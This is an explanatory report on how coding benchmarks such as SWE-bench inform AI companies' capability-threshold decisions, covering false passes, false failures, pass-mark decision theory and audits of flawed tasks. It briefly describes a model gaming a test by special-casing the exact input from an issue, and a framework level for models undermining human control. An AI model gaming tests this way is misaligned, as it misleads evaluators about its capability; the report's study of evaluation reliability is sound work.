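# False passes and false failures in coding tests that decide whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

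## How coding tests inform decisions about dangerous capability

Companies that build the most capable AI models use coding tests to measure how much of a software engineer's work a model can do. They report the scores in product announcements and also use them to help decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company has promised to treat as dangerous by requiring stronger safeguards or a pause. The company makes this promise in a published policy called a frontier safety framework. Automatic graders mark most coding tests, and they pass some wrong solutions and fail some correct ones, so a company can overestimate or underestimate how dangerous its model is.

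### How a repository-level coding test works

Many coding tests have the model work on a repository, the collection of files that make up a piece of software. The standard example is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They looked for issues (reported problems) that each project's programmers had since fixed. The programmers' fix, known as the reference patch, came with unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the software and check the result. SWE-bench reuses those tests to grade the model.

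OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the benchmark's grading. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place, so passing them counts as a sign that the model has resolved the issue. "Pass-to-pass" tests are regression tests that pass both before and after the reference patch, so they catch edits that break something else. The model gets credit for a task only if both groups pass, and its score is the share of tasks for which it gets credit.

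One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function kernS crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test runs kernS on that same text and checks that the answer equals 2*x/(x-1). Nobody reads the model's code, so grading takes little work and is easy to repeat, but the verdict's accuracy depends on the tests that the project's programmers happened to write. They wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to consider how someone else might solve the same problem.

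### Why skill at coding counts as evidence

Much of AI research is programming. Researchers write code to prepare data, train models and measure the results. An AI model that took over this work could speed up the development of its successors, possibly so much that the developer could no longer check each one properly.

OpenAI's first framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, tied this worry to coding at almost every risk level. In its model autonomy category, OpenAI (2023) rated a model "Medium" if it could carry out "well-specified coding tasks" on a small or purpose-made repository, or if it could chain varied actions and acquire resources. A "High" model could do open-ended machine learning work on a production codebase, such as making a code change that trains a new model. One way to reach "Critical" was to conduct AI research with full autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that completing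 well-specified tasks shows a strong understanding of programming, whereas completing open-ended ones would already offer "an immediate speedup for AI research".

In August 2024 OpenAI adopted a version of SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the Medium level. Hired developers had screened out defective tasks from this version. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from the framework in April 2025, explaining that they had played no operational part. That explanation is credible, since the 2023 rules allowed OpenAI to release a model rated Medium.

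### What the thresholds now require

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes AI self-improvement a separate category with two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with those researchers' baseline in 2024. It is Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI describes as "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI would accept either a leading or a lagging indicator of this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. A High model requires tighter security controls. At Critical, OpenAI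 commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

This text remains in place despite several announcements of change. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, but it seems to have published no third version by early December. On 30 November, it published a proposal for limits that the whole industry would share. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants the common benchmarks to be based partly on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts what comes next in a text.

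Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and has revised it more often; version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the policy, describes two ways Anthropic could reach its threshold for AI research and development. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubled pace of improvement, with two years of progress at the baseline rate happening in one. For the second, automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

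The doubling refers to AI capabilities in aggregate. Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition in April 2026 because readers could also take the earlier text to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is a different and probably much lower bar. Zinner reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, based on what it expects from future models.

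Google DeepMind's framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the levels for machine learning research in general terms, as concerning models that could accelerate AI research and development "to potentially destabilizing levels". When a model reaches a relevant level, the company conducts a safety case review before external launch, analysing in detail how it has reduced the risks to manageable levels. For the advanced research levels, it has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner.

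None of these thresholds is a coding score, and over time they have moved further from what coding tests measure directly. OpenAI's Medium level came close to describing SWE-bench. Anthropic's March 2025 policy still had a level for the ability to automate entry-level AI research work, but its current policy concerns the whole research staff or the overall pace of research. The tasks in SWE-bench are mostly small, and OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original set. A model could do very well on such tasks and still be unable to choose a research question or keep a long project on course.

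Coding tests are better suited to ruling out a capability threshold, which means showing with enough confidence that a model is below it, than to showing that a model is above it. A model that truly cannot repair well-described bugs is unlikely to replace a research engineer, let alone all of them. Ruling out a threshold this way depends on the model failing because it lacks the ability, and it becomes harder as models improve and fail less often. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

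Some critics want a threshold based on a measurement. The forum essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never operationally defines a generational improvement or specifies what "several months" means, and that the company certifies its own compliance. It proposes a halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This would remove much of the discretion, but METR calculates the horizon from successes and failures on individual tasks, so grading errors could still affect whether a model is judged to have crossed the new red line.

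### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's framework describes how test scores reach the people who decide. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance. This is a pass mark that signals the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside evaluators or experts who try to draw the dangerous ability out of the model. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

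If the automated scores stay below their pass marks, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action, so a low score can end the inquiry before anyone has rechecked the test. However, the group is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, including how robust the test methods are. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its Astra model.

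### Errors about a solution and errors about a model

A false pass occurs when the tests accept a solution that is wrong or that the model did not honestly produce. In the SymPy task, for example, a model could add a line to kernS that recognises the exact text quoted in the issue and returns the expected answer. The test would pass, but the function would still crash on similar inputs. One of OpenAI's reviewers gave this test the best available rating, but the reviewers were mainly checking whether the tests rejected valid solutions.

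A false failure occurs when the tests reject a correct solution, or when no solution could have passed. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user complained that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The project's programmers decided to retire the setting, and their test checks for a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see. A model that made the setting work instead, which is a sensible reading of the complaint, would fail. In other tasks, the testing environment is so hard to set up reliably that the tests can fail whatever the model writes.

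The decision about the model can also be wrong. A false alarm is deciding that a model has crossed a threshold when it has not, and a missed crossing is deciding that a model is below a threshold when it is above it. OpenAI's stated aim of evaluations with "high precision and high recall" covers both mistakes, since high precision means that few alarms are false and high recall means that few crossings are missed. In the sources, "false positive" commonly means a bad solution that the tests accepted, but in OpenAI's account of SWE-bench Verified it means a good task that the reviewers threw out.

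Errors about solutions tend to cause errors about models in the following way.

| | The model is really below the threshold | The model is really above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False passes raise the score | Risk of a false alarm | Decision probably right, though the score is too high |
| False failures lower the score | Decision probably right, though the score is too low | Risk of a missed crossing |

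Grading errors affect the decision about a model only when they move its score across the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 50 tasks out of 100 and a model solves 54 correctly. If the tests reject 8 of those solutions and accept 2 wrong ones, the reported score is 48, and a model that should have prompted a closer look appears to fall short. With a pass mark of 30, the same ten errors would not change the decision. False passes and false failures also offset each other, so the total can be about right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

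Evaluators can also miss a crossing when the tests produce no false failures. A model's score depends on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it search files, run commands and try again. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. Even if the tests had graded every solution correctly, an evaluator who had only the early scaffold would have badly underrated the model. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do.

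## What each wrong decision costs and where to set the pass mark

A developer that relies on imperfect scores will sometimes misjudge a model. A low pass mark leads to more false alarms, and a high one leads to more missed crossings. To choose a mark sensibly, the developer has to compare how much harm each mistake does, who bears it, and whether it can be undone.

### Who pays for each mistake

After a false alarm, a developer protects a model that did not need protecting. OpenAI would tighten security around a model it wrongly rated High for self-improvement, and would stop development if it wrongly rated the model Critical. Customers might wait longer for a useful product while security staff worked on the wrong model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that the strictest protection of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, may have "substantial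 innovation costs". The developer can later lift the controls and release the model, but it cannot recover the lost months. Staff who have seen several false alarms may also take the next alarm less seriously.

When a developer fails to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, it releases the model or uses it internally without the safeguards that the model's ability calls for. Internal use matters because a model that can automate AI research could do so before any customer sees it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One of its conditions for tracking a capability closely is that the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. A developer also cannot recall model weights once they are stolen.

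| Mistake | Main costs | Who bears them | Can anyone undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Delay, unneeded safeguards, staff time, lost credibility | Mostly the developer, and users who wait | Largely, apart from lost time; trust returns slowly |
| Missed crossing | Theft, misuse or loss of control of an under-protected model | Mostly the public | Sometimes, if the developer notices before harm occurs |

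This split in who bears the consequences gives developers a poor incentive. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe the risks to public safety as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people outside the company. They argue that regulators therefore have better incentives than companies, and more legitimacy, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

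### The probability at which to act

A short calculation turns the two costs into a rule. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed crossing, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer acts as though the model has crossed, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p)F. If it does not act, the expected cost of error is pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when

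pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M).

Suppose the loss from a missed crossing is 19 times the loss from a false alarm, so that M = 19F. The developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1/20, or 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 0.9F from acting and 1.9F from not acting. If the two mistakes cause equal losses, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 50%.

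The rule is standard in other fields. Pauker and Kassirer devised a version for doctors, who should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). Replacing B with M and H with F gives the formula above. In machine learning, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

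Elkan also warns that people often measure the costs from different starting points. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 2 units of damage if the model were dangerous. A missed crossing causes 2 units of damage but saves the 1-unit cost of the safeguards, so M is 1 and the developer should act at 50%. Someone who sets M at 2 will act at 33%, because they have ignored the cost of safeguards when the model is dangerous.

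The developer's decision also depends on whose costs it counts. If M is 19F but the developer counts only the tenth that it would bear itself, it will wait until the probability reaches about 34%.

M, the expected cost of missing a crossing, is very hard to estimate, and small changes in the assumptions can greatly change when the developer should act. Suppose a false alarm costs $100 million and the harm at stake is $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe. If missing the crossing adds a 1% chance of that harm, M is $2 billion and the developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold reaches just under 5%. If it adds a 0.1% chance, M is $200 million and the developer should act at 33%. Nobody can currently tell these two cases apart with confidence. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" because there have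 been few past incidents and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail.

Older industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The limits vary widely by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable annual probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that would kill ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. A developer that took the same approach would give a catastrophe more weight in M than its expected number of deaths implies.

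Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use such risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions, because a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than its risks. They also recommend a wider margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. The F/(F + M) rule can likewise inform a decision but shouldn't settle it. It doesn't provide values for F and M, but a developer that uses it and insists on near certainty before acting has to explain why a missed crossing would do so little harm.

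### Cheap safeguards and training halts

Doctors require more certainty for some treatments than for others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before starting toxic chemotherapy. Some of an AI developer's possible responses are also much more burdensome than others.

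Suppose a missed crossing causes a net loss of 19 units. If the response is a security upgrade that wastes 1 unit when the model turns out to be harmless, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 5%. If the response is a training halt that wastes 19 units, the developer should act at 50%, and if the halt wastes 76 units, at 80%. These figures hold M, the loss from a missed crossing, fixed, but OpenAI reserves a halt for the Critical level, where it expects worse harm. A halt that wastes 19 units if unnecessary but prevents a net loss of 361 if needed would be worthwhile at 5%. The larger loss from an unnecessary halt is therefore a reason to wait for stronger evidence only if the harm a halt prevents does not rise in proportion.

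A developer with several possible responses should consider what each would add to the others. If it has already tightened security, for example, a halt prevents only the damage that the tighter security would not have stopped. This favours taking less disruptive measures early and keeping the halt for stronger evidence. OpenAI partly follows this approach, since it promises in its policy to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before any formal finding.

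Competitors make M harder to estimate, because a halt by one developer prevents less harm if another is about to release an equally capable model with weaker protection. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards in such a case, but only if it announces the change, keeps its protection stronger than the other developer's, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Koessler and colleagues point out a danger that makes such conditions important: if companies count the risk they expect from competitors as part of the background, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

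The simple rule also assumes that the developer must decide now. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive it for a doctor who has no further diagnostic test to order, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive. Further testing is most useful when the probability is close to the rule's cutoff, because the result could then change the decision. The developer can add inexpensive safeguards while it waits, so that the model is not left unprotected.

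### From a probability to a pass mark

The rule gives a probability, but an automated test gives a score. To set a pass mark, the developer has to judge how often models above and below the threshold would reach each score. Suppose it thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed, and it wants to act at 5%. It considers two pass marks on a test of 100 tasks:

| Pass mark | Models above the threshold that fall short | Models below the threshold that fall short | Chance that a model which falls short has crossed |
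|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 95% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 80% | 3.0% |

With the pass mark at 70, a model that falls short still has a 7.3% chance of having crossed the capability threshold, which is too high for the developer to rule out a crossing. With the mark at 50, the chance for a model that falls short is 3%, which is low enough. However, 20% of the models below the threshold reach a mark of 50, compared with 5% for a mark of 70, and each of them needs a closer look. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a pass mark for ruling out a crossing has to be lower than the score a typical dangerous model would get.

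Developers also need a margin for time, because a model that is safe today may have a dangerous successor before the next test. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to one of its Critical Capability Levels. It sets "alert thresholds" marginally below those levels to flag when a model may reach one before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company must assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, with help from outside experts if needed, but reaching the threshold does not by itself mean that the model is dangerous. If rapid progress makes the "safety buffer" too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

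Such a buffer might have to be large. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of the most capable models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that rate, about 7 percentage points a month, a developer that tested every three months would need an alert threshold roughly 21 points below the score it associated with danger, and lower still if progress came in jumps. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so this figure shows only the scale of the problem and should not be used to set the threshold for a real test. Even so, an alert threshold set only "marginally" early could easily be too late.

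Google DeepMind retests in response to events rather than on fixed dates. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it checks whether performance has risen materially since the last fully assessed version, and repeats the assessment only if the change could undermine its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. This saves effort, but the safety decision then depends partly on comparing old and new scores.

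Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. Like alert thresholds, they apply before a model reaches a critical level, but they serve a different purpose. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, explains that an alert threshold warns that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level marks an ability that could itself cause "significant" harm, short of "severe". Reaching a tracked level prompts its own risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. This gives Google DeepMind a less demanding response to a smaller danger, so it does not have to choose between full safeguards and none.

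The tracked levels include one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness, but none for skill at coding or AI research as such. Stealth and situational awareness means a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own deployment. A model reaches that level when, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This wording requires evidence that the model is safe, so weak or ambiguous evidence leads to more caution. The reviewer praises the new levels but finds this definition "notably vague", since Google DeepMind does not specify which tests would settle the question. That is a serious weakness, because a company can always say it has ruled something out if nobody knows what ruling it out would take. *Intolerable Risk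 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same conclusion about a model.

The EU's AI Code of Practice also requires companies that sign it to use testing methods that minimise "under-elicitation", which means failing to draw out everything a model can do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Google DeepMind normally needs cautious evaluations because outsiders might put more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company does. It makes a partial exception for AI research because it doubts that anyone will work much harder than its own staff at using its models for that purpose. There, it may also rely on evidence of how much the models have sped up its own work. That evidence does not depend on a grader,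 but it arrives only after the acceleration has begun.

### The case against heavy precaution

A developer that acts at low probabilities will be wrong most of the time. If it acts on models that each have a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, 19 out of 20 of its alarms will be false. Under the rule, the developer should still act if M is 19F, but F has to include all the harm a false alarm does. If each false alarm makes staff and the public less willing to respond to the next alarm, F is higher than the expense of delay and security alone, and the developer should wait for stronger evidence.

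Koessler and colleagues, who favour safety margins, see a more basic problem in that companies seem to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less how likely the harm is. This can make capability thresholds too restrictive, because malicious people may have no access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. British safety law established the principle, since adopted by many industries, that risk should be reduced until the cost of doing more becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues report that critics call this principle vague and say it makes people harmfully averse to risk and stifles innovation.

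Google DeepMind accepts part of this argument. It recommends less security for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks than for models that substantially accelerate AI research. It reasons that automated defence and social adaptation could offset some of the damage from a stolen model, so stronger protection probably isn't worth the harm to innovation.

These objections are strongest against long halts on thin evidence and much weaker against security measures that the developer will soon need anyway. OpenAI describes its High level for self-improvement partly as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the security and safety research that a Critical model would require. If it wrongly rates a model High, much of the money it spends in response pays for protection it would have needed later.

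### Why lenient tests are not the safe choice

A test that accepts some wrong solutions raises a model's score, which makes the developer more likely to act. If a missed crossing does more harm than a false alarm, this is largely the right direction to err in for a single decision about one model. But developers also compare each model with earlier ones, and false passes can distort that comparison.

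False passes can cause a false alarm and then, if the developer reasonably responds by raising its alert threshold, a missed crossing. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can correctly solve 60 tasks out of 100, and the developer sets its alert threshold at 60. The tests accept 40% of wrong solutions. An early model correctly solves 40 tasks and gets credit for 24 of the 60 it got wrong, so it scores 64. The developer investigates, finds the model harmless and releases it. The developer then concludes that the threshold was too low and raises it to 80. The next model correctly solves 65 tasks and gets credit for 14 of the 35 it got wrong, so it scores 79. This model is above the danger level but doesn't trigger an alert.

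The tests also make the improvement look smaller than it is. The second model solves 25 more tasks than the first, but its score is only 15 points higher, because a better model produces fewer wrong solutions that pass the tests. A developer that reassesses a model only after a material rise in performance could therefore skip an assessment that the model needed.

The example is hypothetical, but the frameworks allow each step. Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold after finding that a model that reached it is still far from the critical level. OpenAI does not ordinarily require extra safety measures for a model derived from one it has already found to be below High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Both policies avoid work that would often be pointless, but they depend on the developer having understood the earlier model correctly. Before raising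 an alert threshold, a developer should find out whether the first model's score was inflated. Late changes to thresholds also call for caution because, according to Koessler and colleagues, companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable.

A test can also be so lenient that it rarely rules out the capability. Suppose 99% of models above the threshold pass, and so do 95% of models below it. If a developer starts with a 10% estimate that its model has crossed the threshold, a pass raises that estimate only to 10.4%. A failure would be informative, but hardly any models fail. The developer must then either treat nearly every new model as dangerous or ignore the test, in which case the leniency provides no protection.

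It is safer to make the tests as accurate as possible and put the caution into the pass mark. A developer can record that it lowered the mark by ten points, explain why, and change it when the consequences of each kind of error change. It cannot do this with uncounted false passes, whose number varies by task and model. Elkan reaches a similar conclusion about classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. He recommends leaving the training examples as they are, estimating the probabilities, and weighing the consequences of each kind of error only when making the decision. People who fear one kind of error often change the mix of training examples instead.

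## Finding correct solutions that the tests reject

Correct solutions that the tests reject are hard to count, because a failed test looks the same whether the solution or the test was at fault. To count them, somebody has to read the task description, the tests and the model's code, and judge what a competent programmer could have written from the description alone.

### Why correct solutions fail

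One cause is overly strict tests, which require details missing from the task description. For example, the test for scikit-learn 14520, a task about the "copy" setting, requires an exact warning that includes the version in which the project deprecated the setting (0.22) and the version in which support for it would end (0.24).

Tests can also depend on a name that the model can't know. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example, pylint 4551, from a project that checks Python code for errors. A user wanted the project's diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmers put part of their fix in a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. If a model's code reads the type hints correctly but uses a different function name,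 the import fails and the test file stops before checking any diagrams.

In other tasks, the tests cover work that the task description leaves out. For sympy 18199, for example, the programmers fixed three separate faults in the function nthroot_mod with one change and wrote tests for all three. The task description mentions only one of these faults, which is that the function misses zero as a root of certain equations. OpenAI found that models often fixed this fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

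A faulty test environment can also cause correct solutions to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a test that needed a program called SoftHSM. The program was missing, so the test software skipped the test, and the grader counted the skip as a failure. In other tasks, the test software started up to 128 parallel processes for small test files and crashed without running any tests.

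Evaluators can find many environment faults by running the tests on the reference patch. If this known fix fails, something other than the model must be wrong. This check doesn't catch overly strict tests, because the project's programmers wrote them to fit the reference patch.

Some evaluators drop tasks that won't run. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation leaves out 16 of the screened benchmark's 500 tasks, typically because the tests need network access or the required software versions clash. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later models. Most of the tasks Epoch AI leaves out were solvable, since 11 of the 16 had been solved by at least one model in another setup. Keeping all 16 and counting them as failures would lower a model's score by up to 3.2 percentage points.

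### OpenAI's three audits

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task with a 2 or 3 on either question. This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI also removed tasks with other major problems, which brought the total removed to 68.3%, and made SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest.

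The 61.1% is probably too high, because one developer was enough to flag a task. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the three together would flag 27% of them. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous", but accepted losing some good tasks to gain more confidence in the rest. All three developers flagged the same task much less often. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, reexamined the ratings and found 112 tasks (6.6%) for which all three called the tests unfair and the description clear, and none noted another major problem.

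GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The score could have risen because OpenAI had removed impossible tasks or because it had removed difficult but solvable ones. To find out which, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a developer would need for them. Scores rose within the groups, most clearly in the two easiest, which contained the most tasks. This supports OpenAI's view that the original test understated what models could do.

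However, some of the removed tasks were solvable. About 539 tasks survived the screening, so the 500 in SWE-bench Verified are nearly all of them. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the surviving tasks and 16% of the whole set, it must have passed roughly 8% of the removed ones. If it had passed none of them, its score on the surviving tasks would have been about 50%.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% the tests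 enforced one way of writing the solution, as in the pylint task. In 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description left out, as in sympy 18199. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected each task's repository, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They classed 249 as broken.

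| Audit | Tasks reviewed | How OpenAI chose them | Share of reviewed tasks judged flawed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | At random | 68.3% (61.1% for unfair tests) | About the same |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 of 500 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 70% (agents), 87% (engineers) | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |

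The SWE-Bench Pro figures also include false passes, because "broken" covers low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the totals are 24.7% for the engineers and 23.3% for the agents, so the two reviews were much closer on false failures than their overall figures suggest. This separation is rough because the engineers often gave one task several labels.

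### Flaws in the hard tasks and in the whole benchmark

The February figure of 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI reviewed, not among all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI reviewed hard tasks, where flaws were most likely, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a task hard for every model.

The 16.4% is correct only if the other 362 tasks are sound, and OpenAI did not review them in this audit. o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests accept the kind of solution that o3 tends to write, but they may reject other correct solutions.

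An earlier check for Epoch AI gave a lower estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the public leaderboard had solved. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. Part of the disagreement with OpenAI may be a matter of judgement. When a test depends on a detail missing from the description, reviewers will call it fair only if they think a good programmer should infer that detail from the project's habits. Brand and Denain say that giving more weight to such habits would bring their estimate closer to 5%.

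Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models to judge all 500 tasks. Each model read only the task description and the tests, then decided whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. The researchers flagged a task when both models reached that conclusion. In a first trial on tasks that people had already assessed, the method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's engineers unsurprisingly counted fewer, because they were looking for nearly impossible tasks, while the models needed to find only one reasonable solution that would fail, even if most programmers would write one that passed.

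The AI judges also found flaws more often in hard tasks. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. An evaluator with little time should therefore start with the tasks that strong models fail, as OpenAI did, but should report the flawed tasks as a share of the whole test.

That share limits how high a developer can set the pass mark. If 16.4% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, an honest model that solved everything would score 83.6%, and a developer with a pass mark of 85% would conclude that it fell short. The real limit is higher, since OpenAI called some of the tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible, and GPT-5.2 passed 31 nearly impossible ones, apparently with help from memory. Still, a developer should not set a pass mark close to 100% until it has checked how much of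 the test a perfect programmer could pass.

### Why maintainers accepted so few rejected patches

A result from METR's study of AI-written code seems to contradict OpenAI's. METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a software project. As a side check, they reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the SWE-bench grader had rejected. The maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 19%). METR took this as support for assuming, in its main analysis, that the grader rejected no acceptable patches.

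Both findings can be correct, partly because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues on which the tests had rejected an acceptable one. A flawed test causes no false failure when the model's patch is wrong, because the grader is right to reject it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) draws the same distinction in discussing SWE-ABS, a project that added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-ABS researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had added tests tied to behaviour specific to the reference patch, but this count does not measure the share of valid patches that such tests reject.

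The maintainers also required more than correctness. They could reject a working patch for its style, and they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes METR showed them, even though the projects had adopted those fixes. They may also have shared some of the unwritten preferences behind the tests. For example, a scikit-learn maintainer who wanted to retire the "copy" setting would have good reason to reject a patch that made it work.

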